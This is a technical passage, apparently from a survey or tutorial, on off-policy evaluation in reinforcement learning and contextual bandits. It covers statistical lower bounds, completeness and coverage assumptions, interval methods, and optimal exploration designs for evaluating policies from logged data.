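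Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that covering the features evenly is not enough to evaluate a policy over a sequence of decisions. They assume that every policy's value function is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with no feature vector longer than 1. The log consists of transitions drawn independently at each step. It covers the features as evenly as possible, with the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ equal to $1/d$, its maximum. Any method still needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records, where $H$ is the number of steps, to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

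One example has eight features and ten steps, with four ordinary states and one special state at each step. The log contains only actions taken in the ordinary states. The first action leads to the special state at the next step. The second leads from an ordinary state to the ordinary state in the same position at the next step.

The special state's features are half the sum of the features of the four ordinary states under the first action. Those four have equal values, so by linearity the special state is worth twice as much as any one of them. Taking the first action in an ordinary state is worth the same as being in the special state that follows, so values double with each step back from the end.

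At the last step, an ordinary state gives a reward of +1 or −1. If the average reward is 0, a policy that starts in the first special state has a value of 0. If the average is 1/1,024, ten doublings give the policy a value of 1. The distribution of the log differs between these two environments only in that average. Telling them apart takes on the order of a million records, since $(8/2)^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$.

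Fitting value functions backward from the last step gives an unbiased estimate, but its error doubles at every step, even under the assumption that all policies have linear value functions. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that, under this assumption, knowing one policy's return provides no information about another's.

The log covers every direction in feature space, and its linear coverage coefficient is only 8, but it contains no rewards from the special states. A single reward recorded in one of those states at the first step would distinguish the two environments, because it is 0.5 in one and 0 in the other. The analyst could also notice the danger from the logged transitions. In the feature-dynamics coverage calculation from *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, the predicted features double at every step, while the true features of the special state stay the same.

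### Decisive states that look alike

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) asked in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* whether better coverage of states would solve the problem. In their first theorem, no policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as the log does. There are only two candidate value functions, and one of them is correct for every policy. The number of records any method needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

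In a version of their example without discounting, only the first choice matters. Action 1 pays 3/8. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden set of "reachable" states, which make up a half or a quarter of all the intermediate states. From a reachable state the process moves to X, which pays 1, or to Y, which pays nothing. From an unreachable state it moves to Z or Y. The environment belongs to one of two families:

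| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged chances of X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

The log samples all intermediate states equally often, including those that no policy can reach. With this sampling, the next state has the same distribution in both families, as the last row shows. The reward at Z would distinguish the two families, but the log does not contain it. The coverage condition does not require the log to include this reward, because no policy can reach Z.

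Each candidate value function is also consistent with the logged transitions. The first gives every intermediate state a value of 1/4, which matches the value computed from the transitions, $\frac18\times1+\frac38\times\frac13=\frac14$. The second gives every intermediate state a value of 1/2, which also matches, since $\frac18\times1+\frac38\times1=\frac12$.

Repeated visits to an intermediate state would help, because a state that has once led to X must be reachable. But repeats are very rare when states far outnumber records, and sixty yes-or-no measurements allow about $10^{18}$ states. With that many states, the proof shows that for logs of up to 50,000 records, any method picks the wrong family at least a quarter of the time in some environment. Taking action 2 a few dozen times would give a fairly reliable answer. The theorem is about learning a good policy, but it extends directly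 to evaluation, because the best first action depends only on the value of action 2.

A log with states that no policy can reach is somewhat artificial, so Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for logs that consist of visits by actual policies. The required number of records then grows as the smallest of three quantities: one that increases with the number of states, one that is exponential in the coverage coefficient, and one that is exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$.

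Both theorems assume that the log consists of separate transitions, so the analyst can't see what came before each one. Whole trajectories would solve the example in the table, because a run that starts with action 2 passes only through reachable states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) proves that trajectories are not enough in general if the function class is only known to contain the target policy's value function. In the paper's construction, the coverage coefficient grows no faster than $H^3$, yet evaluation requires a number of trajectories exponential in $H$.

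Jia and colleagues obtain this result by adding extra steps before each original one. During each extra step, the target policy stays in its current state, while the logging policy has a 50% chance of jumping to a random state drawn from the log's usual distribution. Enough extra steps break the connection between the earlier and later parts of nearly every logged run, much as a gate erases the first step in Jajoo's corridors. Jia and colleagues also identify a coefficient that does predict the difficulty. It measures coverage after merging states that no candidate function distinguishes, and coverage in this merged model can be exponentially worse than in the original.

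### Assumptions that make the problem tractable

The best-known remedy is *Bellman completeness*, the assumption behind the standard theory of linear coverage. It applies to any class of candidate functions, not only linear ones. Define the one-step update of a function $f$ as

$$(T^\pi f)(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[f(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the target policy's action there. The class is Bellman complete if the update of every function in the class is also in the class. A method that works backward then has a correct answer available at every step, even when its estimate for the following step is slightly wrong. This prevents the errors from multiplying. As Wang and colleagues note, Chen and Jiang had already shown in 2019 that with this assumption and good feature coverage, the number of records required for evaluation is only polynomial in the horizon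 and the number of features. Separate transitions are enough.

Completeness fails in both of the earlier examples. In the example with special states, the doubling rule holds for the true value function but not for the update of a slightly wrong value function. In the example with hidden sets, suppose the second family is the true one and the analyst updates the first candidate. The update is 1/2 at reachable states and 1/6 at unreachable ones, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of reachable states.

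Foster and colleagues point out that adding a single function to the class can destroy completeness, because the class must also contain the new function's update. An analyst who doubts the model therefore cannot simply choose a larger class, as they could in ordinary regression.

Another remedy keeps the assumption that every policy's value function is linear, but also requires the log to contain whole trajectories and to cover the visits of every policy. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) proved in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* that these conditions are enough to learn a near-optimal policy from a polynomial number of trajectories.

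Their method deals with states where the choice of action hardly affects the total reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives 0.5 now and 0.5 later. Both total 1, so the two actions may have identical features, and then no function of the features can predict the immediate reward. The method follows the logged run through such states, adding up the rewards, until it reaches a state where the choice matters, and then adds that state's estimated value. The average of this total is again linear in the features. Calculating it requires consecutive steps from the same run, which separate transitions do not provide.

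This result does not cover evaluation, because the method never estimates the value of a policy chosen in advance. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) provides a guarantee for evaluation when the analyst knows the logging policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

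The 2024 learning method has no known efficient implementation. Zheng (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability*, found a polynomial-time algorithm for the same learning task, using one regression per step. It returns a good policy without requiring the logging probabilities, but it does not evaluate a given policy either.

| Task | Value functions | Log | Records needed | Source |
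|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, learning | Linear for every policy | Separate transitions, even feature coverage | Exponential in $H$ | Wang and colleagues |
| Evaluation, learning | Class contains every policy's | Separate transitions, all policies covered | Grows with number of states | Foster and colleagues |
| Evaluation | Class contains the target policy's | Whole trajectories, target policy covered | Exponential in $H$ | Jia and colleagues |
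| Evaluation | Bellman complete, linear class | Separate transitions, good feature coverage | Polynomial | Chen and Jiang |
| Learning | Linear for every policy | Whole trajectories, all policies covered | Polynomial | Tkachuk and colleagues, 2024; Zheng |
| Evaluation | Linear for every policy | As above, logging policy known | Polynomial | Tkachuk and colleagues, 2025 |

The positive results for trajectories require a log that covers all policies, which is a strong assumption. Learning can remain hard when the log covers only an optimal policy's visits and the analyst models only the optimal value function. For that case, *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* proves that the number of whole trajectories needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as the smaller of $2^H$ and the square root of the number of states.

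### How much do worst cases say about ordinary problems?

A lower bound of this kind shows that no method works in every environment satisfying the stated assumptions. It doesn't imply that a typical log is uninformative. Jajoo says that the corridors illustrate a worst-case family, not typical navigation tasks.

Many problems probably lie between these constructions and full completeness. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Zanette, 2023) measures how far a problem is from completeness with a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The Bellman error of a candidate function $f$ is the difference between $f$ and its update. Some of that error may remain after replacing $f$ with the function in the class closest to the update, and $\beta$ is the largest fraction that can remain. Zanette's error bound for evaluation contains the factor $1/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta=0.7$,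 the bound is about 3.3 times as large as under completeness, so the same guarantee requires about 11 times as many records.

In Foster and colleagues' example, the wrong candidate is the closest function to its own update, so $\beta$ is 1 and the bound is infinite. But $\beta$ depends on the true transition probabilities, so an analyst usually can't calculate it from the log to find out how close a real problem is to the worst case.

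The example with hidden sets only works if transitions are random. Foster and colleagues note that if every action in every state has a single fixed outcome, realisability and their coverage condition are enough for efficient learning.

"Exponential" and "polynomial" also describe how requirements grow, not how large they are at a particular horizon. Jajoo's exponential problem requires 1,110 episodes at horizon 12. With ten steps, five features, a coverage coefficient of 2 and a permitted error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the polynomial guarantee for evaluation requires about 40 billion trajectories, before constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound, so real problems that satisfy the guarantee's assumptions may need far fewer.

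The structure of the corridors could plausibly occur in practice. For example, a supervisor on test drives might often take the wheel and return the car to the middle of its lane. The log would contain every position on the road many times, but few long stretches in which the car kept driving after its own mistakes without intervention. A target policy that drives without a supervisor would produce only such stretches. An analyst who knows the target policy can check for this problem by counting the logged runs that match it from start to finish. In Jajoo's problem at horizon 24, that count would be about six out of 143,982.

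## What can be said about uncovered behaviour without new data?

An analyst who can't collect more data can deal with a gap in the log by either adding an assumption or asking a different question. Without an assumption, the target policy's value in the three-action example can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Assuming that C's average reward is within 0.2 of B's, which is 0.5, narrows the range to between $0.25+0.5\times0.3=0.40$ and $0.25+0.5\times0.7=0.60$. The log contains no evidence for the figure of 0.2.

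### Smoothness across contexts

Khan and colleagues apply this idea to contexts. For each action, they assume that similar contexts have similar average rewards:

$$|\bar r(x,a)-\bar r(x',a)|\ \le\ L\,d(x,x').$$

Here $d$ is a distance between contexts, and $L$ limits how fast the average reward can change. A smaller $L$ is a stronger assumption.

Suppose doctors gave a drug only to patients aged 60 or under, and 70% of the 60-year-olds recovered. If the recovery rate changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, the drug would cure between 60% and 80% of 70-year-olds, but anywhere from 40% to 100% of 90-year-olds. Every other logged age also gives a lower and an upper bound, and the analyst keeps the tightest:

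$$\max_{x'\ \text{logged}}\big[\hat r(x',a)-L\,d(x,x')\big]\ \le\ \bar r(x,a)\ \le\ \min_{x'\ \text{logged}}\big[\hat r(x',a)+L\,d(x,x')\big].$$

Averaging these bounds over the target policy's unlogged choices and adding the estimate for its logged choices gives an interval for the policy's value. Khan and colleagues prove that this interval converges to the narrowest one the assumption allows. But with eight measurements per context, halving the typical error in an endpoint can take about 1,000 times as many records. The usual formulas for confidence intervals do not apply when convergence is this slow.

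Khan and colleagues tested the method on a public yeast dataset of 1,299 cases, each with eight measurements and belonging to one of four classes. An action is a guess at the class, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. The target policy guesses each class with the probability given by a fitted model. The logging policy does the same, except that it never guesses a class whose probability is below 5%. The table gives results from 10,000 simulated logs of each size. An interval counts as correct if the true value lies inside it or within 0.01 of it.

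| Limit $L$ | Reward model within limit, 1,000 records | Same, 10,000 records | Interval correct, 1,000 records | Same, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 11% | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 65% | 97% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 98% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 75% | 99% |

The larger logs are strong evidence against smoothness limits of 1 and 2, because the fitted rewards change faster than those limits allow. The remaining limits are weak. At $L=5$, the reward in one case does not bound the reward in another at a distance of 0.2 or more. The check depends on the reward model, since a different model could have different slopes. Even without a smoothness limit, a quarter of the intervals from 1,000 records are wrong, because they do not allow for sampling error.

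A second test used an hour of data from Yahoo's front page, which had chosen news articles at random. Khan and colleagues kept only the records that could have come from a more cautious policy, which showed users with a low score on one feature only the more promising half of the articles. They then evaluated policies that would show all articles to more of these users. With $L=1$, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the assumption-free ones, with the smallest gain for the policy that left the log's support most often. A fitted model overestimated the policies' values. Khan and colleagues could check this against the full random data, which someone with only the cautious log would not have.

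The log gives only a lower limit for $L$, namely the steepest change among logged contexts. Recovery rates could fall much faster after age 75 than they did before 60. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest finding the largest $L$ at which the desired conclusion still holds and judging whether that value is plausible, rather than fixing $L$ in advance. In the Yahoo example, one policy reaches a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as $L$ is no more than 0.5.

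### Extrapolation with a fitted model

A fitted reward model gives a single number where smoothness gives an interval. Sachdeva and colleagues derive the bias that results when an analyst uses correct weights for the logged actions and predictions $\hat r$ for the unlogged ones:

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\big(\hat r(x,a)-\bar r(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

Only the model's errors on unlogged actions appear in this formula, but the usual test, predicting a held-out part of the log, measures its errors on logged actions.

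Suppose a log contains cars braking from 30 and 60 miles per hour, and the target policy sometimes drives at 80. A straight line fits the average braking distances at the two logged speeds perfectly. But braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the line's prediction for 80 is about 16% too short.

For sequences, *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) separates the error due to fit from the error due to coverage. Scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\eta$ measure the model's prediction error on the logging policy's own runs. The policy's value in the model then differs from its true value by at most

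$$\delta(c)+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}.$$

Here $\delta(c)$ is the probability that the target policy ever reaches a history and action that it reaches more than $c$ times as often as the logging policy does. For $c=10$, $\delta(10)=0.3$ and $\eta=0.001$, the bound is about 0.36, and making the model's error ten times smaller only lowers it to about 0.32. With a perfect fit, the best bound over all $c$ is the probability that the target policy ever leaves the log's support. The paper does not claim that a finite dataset is enough to estimate these quantities.

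As Chen and colleagues point out, replacing the missing data with a model turns a sampling problem into a question of whether the model is correct, and effective sample size and similar measures of overlap do not address that question.

Logs from other domains, such as other countries or hospitals, can sometimes be used to evaluate actions that the local system never took. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* takes this approach, which requires some part of the reward function to be the same across domains. Analysts can check this requirement against the local log for actions that the domains share, but not for actions missing from that log.

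### Comparisons at a decision boundary

In their study of Mercari's coupons, Narita and colleagues compared customers on either side of a deterministic policy's decision boundary. To find such customers, they averaged the logging policy's probability of an action over a small ball around a context and let the ball shrink. Inside a region where the policy always offers a coupon, the limit is 1. On its boundary, the limit is typically 1/2, so both customers who were offered a coupon and customers who were not can be found arbitrarily close by. If average rewards change continuously with context, comparing these customers gives the coupon's effect at the boundary.

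The correction can be large. At Mercari, customers the policy selected for a coupon spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending, apparently because the policy tended to select people who were unlikely to buy. Among customers close to the boundary, the estimated effect was positive, between 35% and 92% of average spending depending on how close they had to be. The strictest limit left only 2,758 of 89,486 customers and gave an estimate of 35%, with a standard error of 59 percentage points. The loosest left 9,602 customers and gave 72%, with a standard error of 21 points, but the customers being compared were less alike.

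Continuity is roughly enough to evaluate a policy that moves the boundary slightly. For larger changes, Narita and colleagues need to assume that the difference between actions is constant. In a simulation with a deterministic logging policy, their method had a typical error of about 0.06, against 0.34 for a linear reward model. But they built the constant difference into the simulation, so it did not test that assumption. If the coupon's effect varies along the boundary in a real log, the assumption is false, but an effect that is constant there may still vary elsewhere.

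*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses randomness in users' clicks rather than in the system's rankings. A user's clicks are still partly random even if the system always ranks items in the same order for that user. However, clicks alone can't show how users would respond to an item the system never displayed.

### Intervals from a class of value functions

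Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, obtain an interval for sequential decisions by assuming that the true value function belongs to a chosen class $\mathcal Q$. For a candidate value function $q$ and any weights $w$ on the logged pairs, define

$$L(w,q)=\mathbb{E}\big[q(s_0,a_0)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[w(s,a)\big(r+\gamma q(s',a')-q(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

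where $a_0$ and $a'$ are the target policy's actions. If $q$ is the true value function, the inner bracket averages zero at every logged pair, so $L(w,q)$ equals the policy's value for any $w$. The range of $L(w,q)$ over the class therefore contains the true value, and the analyst can choose the weights that make this range as narrow as possible:

$$\max_w\min_{q\in\mathcal Q}L(w,q)\ \le\ J(\pi)\ \le\ \min_w\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}L(w,q).$$

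The three-action example needs only one step. The log has no records of C, so weights apply to A and B alone, and

$$L=0.2q_A+0.3q_B+0.5q_C+0.9w_A(0.5-q_A)+0.1w_B(0.5-q_B).$$

Let $\mathcal Q$ contain every function with $q_C$ within 0.2 of $q_B$. The best weights are $w_A=0.2/0.9$ and $w_B=8$, which give $L=0.5+0.5(q_C-q_B)$ and again the interval from 0.40 to 0.60. Each record of B has weight 8 because it counts three times for B itself and five times as a substitute for C.

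A narrower class can make the interval precise but wrong. In the earlier drug-dose example, allowing only straight lines shrinks the interval to the single point 0.5, but the true value is 0.25 if the third dose is toxic.

Conversely, Jiang and Huang prove that an interval of the same kind is valid even when $\mathcal Q$ is wrong, if the class of weights contains the true ratio of the target policy's visits to the log's. But that ratio does not exist where the log has no support, so validity there depends on $\mathcal Q$ alone. If the interval's upper end falls below its lower end, $\mathcal Q$ may be wrong. With exact averages, which the derivation assumes, this can't happen when $\mathcal Q$ contains the true value function, but with finite data sampling error can also cause it.

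Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) account for sampling error in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*. They start with a class of functions of limited complexity, defined by a measure of similarity between state-action pairs. They keep every function in the class whose errors on the logged transitions are small enough to be due to chance, and report the lowest and highest policy values among them. If the class contains the true value function, these bounds hold with a probability chosen in advance.

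In tests on two simulated control tasks, describing each pair with fewer features gave narrower intervals, but Feng and colleagues warn that this makes the class more likely to exclude the true function. Their method can also check an estimate from another source, and in these tests it flagged and corrected some inaccurate ones. Because the check relies on logged transitions, functions that fit those transitions equally well all pass, even if they assign different values to unlogged actions.

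### Evaluating a different policy

An analyst who doubts all of these assumptions can change the policy instead. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways for a learning algorithm to deal with missing support:

- *Action restriction* bans unlogged actions and rescales the remaining probabilities. The target policy in the example would choose A with probability 0.4 and B with 0.6, and the log determines its value, 0.5.
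- *Reward extrapolation* allows every action and fills in the missing rewards, either with the lowest possible reward or with a model's predictions.
- *Policy restriction* considers only policies that choose unlogged actions with a total probability of at most $\kappa$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the assumption-free interval for any such policy is at most $\kappa$ wide.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested these remedies on image classification and credit-card data, with up to about 80% of actions missing from the log's support. Policy restriction and the doubly robust method, which extrapolates with a reward model, did well on both datasets. Action restriction did poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. When they withheld some input features from the reward model, the doubly robust method became much worse. Policy restriction does not use a reward model and was unaffected,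 so they recommend it for practical use. These experiments measured how good the learned policies were, not how accurately they could be evaluated.

Both kinds of restriction leave the original policy unevaluated. *DOLCE* (2025) makes a similar objection to trimming, which drops cases with no comparable records. Trimming makes an estimate more stable but changes the population it describes, so the estimate cannot answer questions about the dropped cases.

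*Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025) goes further and trains policies to be easy to evaluate. The training objective is the policy's expected reward minus $\beta$ times the squared error of an evaluator's predictions. With a fixed evaluator, raising $\beta$ cannot increase the expected reward of the policy that maximises this objective. If a higher penalty led to a policy with more reward and no more error, that policy would already have scored better on the objective under the lower penalty.

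To reduce this trade-off, Deshmukh and colleagues train the evaluator together with the policy. The evaluator predicts the policy's value from its results in a few short test scenarios. The table compares the evaluator's average error on three simulated robot tasks with that of the best standard off-policy method applied to an ordinarily trained policy.

| Task | Error, best standard method | Error, trained evaluator | Reward relative to ordinary training |
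|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5.3 | 4.2 | 105% |
| Reacher | 35.3 | 13.9 | 100% |
| Ant | 15.8 | 16.5 | 100% |

Only the improvement on Reacher is clearly larger than the noise. In a separate navigation task, the best standard method had an error of 2.11 on the ordinary policy and 1.97 on the evaluation-aware one, while the trained evaluator had an error of 1.65. Most of the improvement on that task came from the evaluator and its extra data, and less came from policy changes that would help other methods.

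The approach gives up the main advantage of off-policy evaluation, because it requires running the new policy. On the robot tasks, training took ten million steps in the environment where the policy was to be used, and the evaluator learned from the rewards obtained there. The approach therefore can't help someone who has only a hospital's old records. It could suit a developer whose simulator is accurate for the new behaviour.

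### Reasons from outside the log

Two environments can produce the same log even if an assumption holds in one and fails in the other, provided it fails only at unlogged actions. A test that uses only the log passes equally often in both, so passing doesn't show whether the assumption holds. Failing can be informative if the assumption also restricts logged behaviour, as the smoothness limits in the yeast data and the assumption of a constant coupon effect do. The assumption that C is within 0.2 of B restricts only C once B's average is known, so no log without C can refute it.

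Extrapolation is much easier to justify when independent evidence supports the assumption behind it. Physicists and engineers have measured braking at many speeds, so an analyst can rely on the square law at 80 miles per hour even if the log stops at 60. The law does not predict how other drivers react to a faster car, so that part of the policy's value remains uncertain. Climate researchers face a similar problem when they estimate how likely a heat wave would have been without human emissions. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has observed that climate, so researchers rely on models and physical constraints. Chen and colleagues also suggest that conservation laws could give tighter bounds than general smoothness, but how to do this for sequences is still an open problem.

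Earlier experiments can provide more direct evidence. Mercari trained its coupon policy on data from a past randomised test. If that test included customers far from the present boundary, its data could show whether the coupon affected them in the same way as customers near it, although customers may have changed since. In the three-action example, suppose an earlier trial recorded 100 uses of C with an average reward of 0.5. The 95% interval for C's average reward would be about 0.40 to 0.60, which would put the target policy's value between 0.45 and 0.55, ignoring sampling error for A and B. This range is half as wide as the one from the assumption about B, but it relies on the trial's cases being similar to those the policy will face.

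## Which exploratory actions improve an evaluation most?

Anyone who can run new trials can try C and record the reward, so they don't have to assume anything about C. An *exploratory action* is one taken to produce data, not because anyone thinks it is best. Trials take time and money, so it matters which ones reduce the evaluation's error most.

### Exploring for an evaluation

Most exploration methods have a different goal. A learner that maximizes reward tries an uncertain action only while it might beat the action that currently looks best. A search for the best policy can accept more bad results, but it also drops an action once the data show that it is inferior. Suppose C has averaged 0.2 over 100 trials, against 0.5 for A and B. Both kinds of learner would soon stop trying C, but it remains the most useful action to try for the evaluation, because the target policy chooses it half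 the time and its average is still the least certain.

Another goal is to learn the whole environment. ASID (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) has a robot handle an object in the way that reveals most about physical properties such as friction, then tunes a simulator to match. It chooses the exploration policy that minimises the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the inverse Fisher information matrix, a criterion called *A-optimality*. For a single decision with reward variances $\sigma^2(a)$ and logging probabilities $\mu(a)$, the trace is $\sum_a\sigma^2(a)/(n\mu(a))$, so the variance of each action's estimated mean reward counts equally.

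To evaluate one policy, exploration only needs to reduce the Cramér-Rao bound for that policy's value, $\sum_a\pi(a)^2\sigma^2(a)/(n\mu(a))$, which excludes actions the policy never takes. In the catalogue of 10,000 items, the target policy chooses among only ten. If all items are equally noisy, the A-optimal design allocates 99.9% of its trials to items the policy would never recommend.

### The best design for a single decision

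To find the best logging probabilities, minimise

$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\sigma^2(a)}{\mu(a)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_a\mu(a)=1.$$

Raising $\mu(a)$ slightly lowers the sum at a rate of $\pi(a)^2\sigma^2(a)/\mu(a)^2$. If this rate were higher for one action than for another, moving some probability to the first would lower the sum further. At the minimum the rates are therefore equal, which gives

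$$\mu^*(a)=\frac{\pi(a)\,\sigma(a)}{\sum_b\pi(b)\,\sigma(b)},$$

and the sum becomes $\big(\sum_a\pi(a)\sigma(a)\big)^2$. Running the target policy itself gives $\sum_a\pi(a)\sigma^2(a)$. This is never smaller, and it is larger whenever the target policy mixes actions with different amounts of noise.

Suppose a target policy chooses equally between a risky action that fails half the time and a reliable one that fails 1% of the time. The best design tries the risky action in 83% of trials, because the reliable one's failure rate takes fewer trials to estimate. The variance per trial is then 0.090, compared with 0.130 for running the target policy, which would need about 45% more trials for the same precision. If an analyst runs the target policy and simply averages all the outcomes, the variance rises to 0.190 because random variation in how often each action is chosen adds to the error.

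If all actions are equally noisy, or the target policy always takes the same action in a given context, nothing beats running it.

Douglas and colleagues reach a different rule because they design for plain inverse propensity weighting. For outcomes of 0 or 1, they find that the optimal share of trials for each action is proportional to $\pi(a)\sqrt{\bar r(a)}$, where $\bar r(a)$ is the action's average outcome. They conclude that trials should go to actions with high rewards rather than highly variable ones. But this conclusion depends on the estimator. For the same problem, their rule assigns the risky action 88% of the trials if the analyst records failures as 1, and 42% if the analyst records successes as 1. With an estimator that averages each action's outcomes separately, the best design assigns it 83% in both cases.

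### Topping up an existing log

Organisations rarely start without data. Suppose the log in the three-action example contains 9,000 records of A, 1,000 of B and none of C, and there is money for 1,000 more trials. If $N_a$ is the number of old records of an action and $n_a$ the number of new ones, the variance to minimise is

$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\sigma^2(a)}{N_a+n_a}.$$

With a variance of 0.25 for every action, the numerators are 0.01 for A, 0.0225 for B and 0.0625 for C.

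| Use of the 1,000 new trials | New trials of A, B, C | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the old logging policy | 900, 100, 0 | infinite |
| Try all actions equally | 333, 333, 333 | 0.0143 |
| Run the target policy | 200, 300, 500 | 0.0120 |
| Try only C | 0, 0, 1,000 | 0.0093 |

Trying only C is the best way to allocate the trials. The target policy would need about 1,780 trials to match it, because half of them go to actions that the log already covers.

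In general, the next trial should go to the action with the largest $\pi(a)\sigma(a)/(N_a+n_a)$. Here, C has the largest value for the first 1,667 trials. After that, C and B share the trials in a ratio of 5 to 3, and A gets none until 35,000 trials have been run. If C's standard deviation were below 0.3, instead of the 0.5 assumed here, some of the 1,000 trials would be better used on B.

The same problem with contexts is the subject of Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*. They look for a policy $\nu$ to collect the new records, which will make up a share $\alpha$ of the combined data. In each context they minimise

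$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2\;\mathbb{E}[r^2\mid x,a]}{(1-\alpha)\,\mu(a\mid x)+\alpha\,\nu(a\mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the average of the old and new policies, as in the weights for pooled logs from several policies. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the minimum. If the old log lacks an action that the target policy uses, the sum is infinite unless $\nu$ includes that action, so the solution always fills gaps in support.

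The best design also depends on the estimator. Tucker and Joachims prove that if the analyst weights each record by its own logging policy alone, the best $\nu$ does not depend on the old log. The variance then splits into separate parts for the old and new records, so new trials cannot make up for gaps in the old log. In the three-action example, if $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ were the same for every action, the best $\nu$ would be the target policy rather than one concentrated on C.

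The average squared reward $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ is usually unknown. Tucker and Joachims suggest either treating it as equal for all actions, which minimises an upper bound on the variance, or predicting it from the old log. A poor prediction makes the design less efficient but does not bias the estimate, as long as the prediction is above zero.

### When the target or the rewards are uncertain

An organisation often has to collect data before it knows exactly which policy it will evaluate. Douglas and colleagues work out the best data-collection design for inverse propensity weighting, depending on what the organisation knows. When something is unknown, the best design is the one with the smallest worst-case error.

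| Known in advance | Best logging probability in each context |
|---|---|
| Neither target policy nor rewards | Equal for all actions |
| Average rewards only | Proportional to $\bar r/(c+\bar r^2)$ |
| Target policy only | The target policy's own |
| Both | Proportional to $\pi\sqrt{\bar r}$ |

The second row holds because the worst target policy for a given log always picks the action whose value is estimated least accurately from that log. For a policy that always picks $a$, the variance per record is $\bar r(a)/\mu(a)-\bar r(a)^2$. The design therefore makes this variance the same for every action, and $c$ is the common value at which the probabilities add up to 1.

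To illustrate the last row, suppose users accept one item 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the target policy shows the less popular item in 90% of cases. The best design shows the popular item 25% of the time instead of 10%. The resulting estimate has 24% lower variance than one from running the target policy, and users accept 30% of recommendations instead of 18%. Douglas and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are 0 or 1, the best design always earns at least as much during data collection as the target policy would.

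That is good news only if 1 is a good outcome. If 1 means failure, the same theorem implies that the best design causes at least as many failures as the target policy, and limiting that harm is a separate problem. In the example with the risky and reliable actions, 44% of the trials would fail, compared with 26% under the target policy.

If there are several candidate policies, the designer can assign a probability to each and replace $\pi(a\mid x)$ with its root mean square across them, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\pi(a\mid x)^2]}$. Suppose ten candidates are equally likely. One candidate always chooses item A and the other nine never do, while all ten choose item B with probability 0.1. Both items have an average probability of 0.1, but the root mean square is 0.32 for A and 0.1 for B. If their rewards are equal, A should get about three times as many trials as B, because the evaluation of one candidate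 depends entirely on A.

Predicted rewards cause a different difficulty. A prediction that is too low by chance gives an action too few trials, and the weights on its records become large. In simulations by Douglas and colleagues, a design based on noisy predictions could be worse than simply running the target policy. Their remedy is to move each prediction a fraction $w$ of the way toward the average prediction in that context, with

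$$w=1-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat r,r)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)}$$

computed on records that did not train the predictor. If the predictions have a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of 0.01 with the actual rewards, $w$ is 0.75, so the design uses only a quarter of the predicted differences. With this correction, the simulated design beat running the target policy at every noise level tested.

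In the earlier simulation, good predictions also made 1,000 personalised records as useful as 100,000 uniform ones. A larger simulation had 100,000 items and a target policy that used 200 of them. Among logging policies that tried only the items with the highest predicted rewards, the one that gave the most accurate evaluation used the top 181 items with 1,000 records and the top 249 with 100,000 records.

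If a design may leave items out, minimising squared error alone can favour an uninformative design. Douglas and colleagues point out that a log containing only actions the target policy never takes always yields an estimate of zero. This estimate has zero variance, and in a small sample its squared error may be lower than that of an estimate from a design that includes the target policy's actions, but it contains no information about the target policy.

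### Comparing two policies

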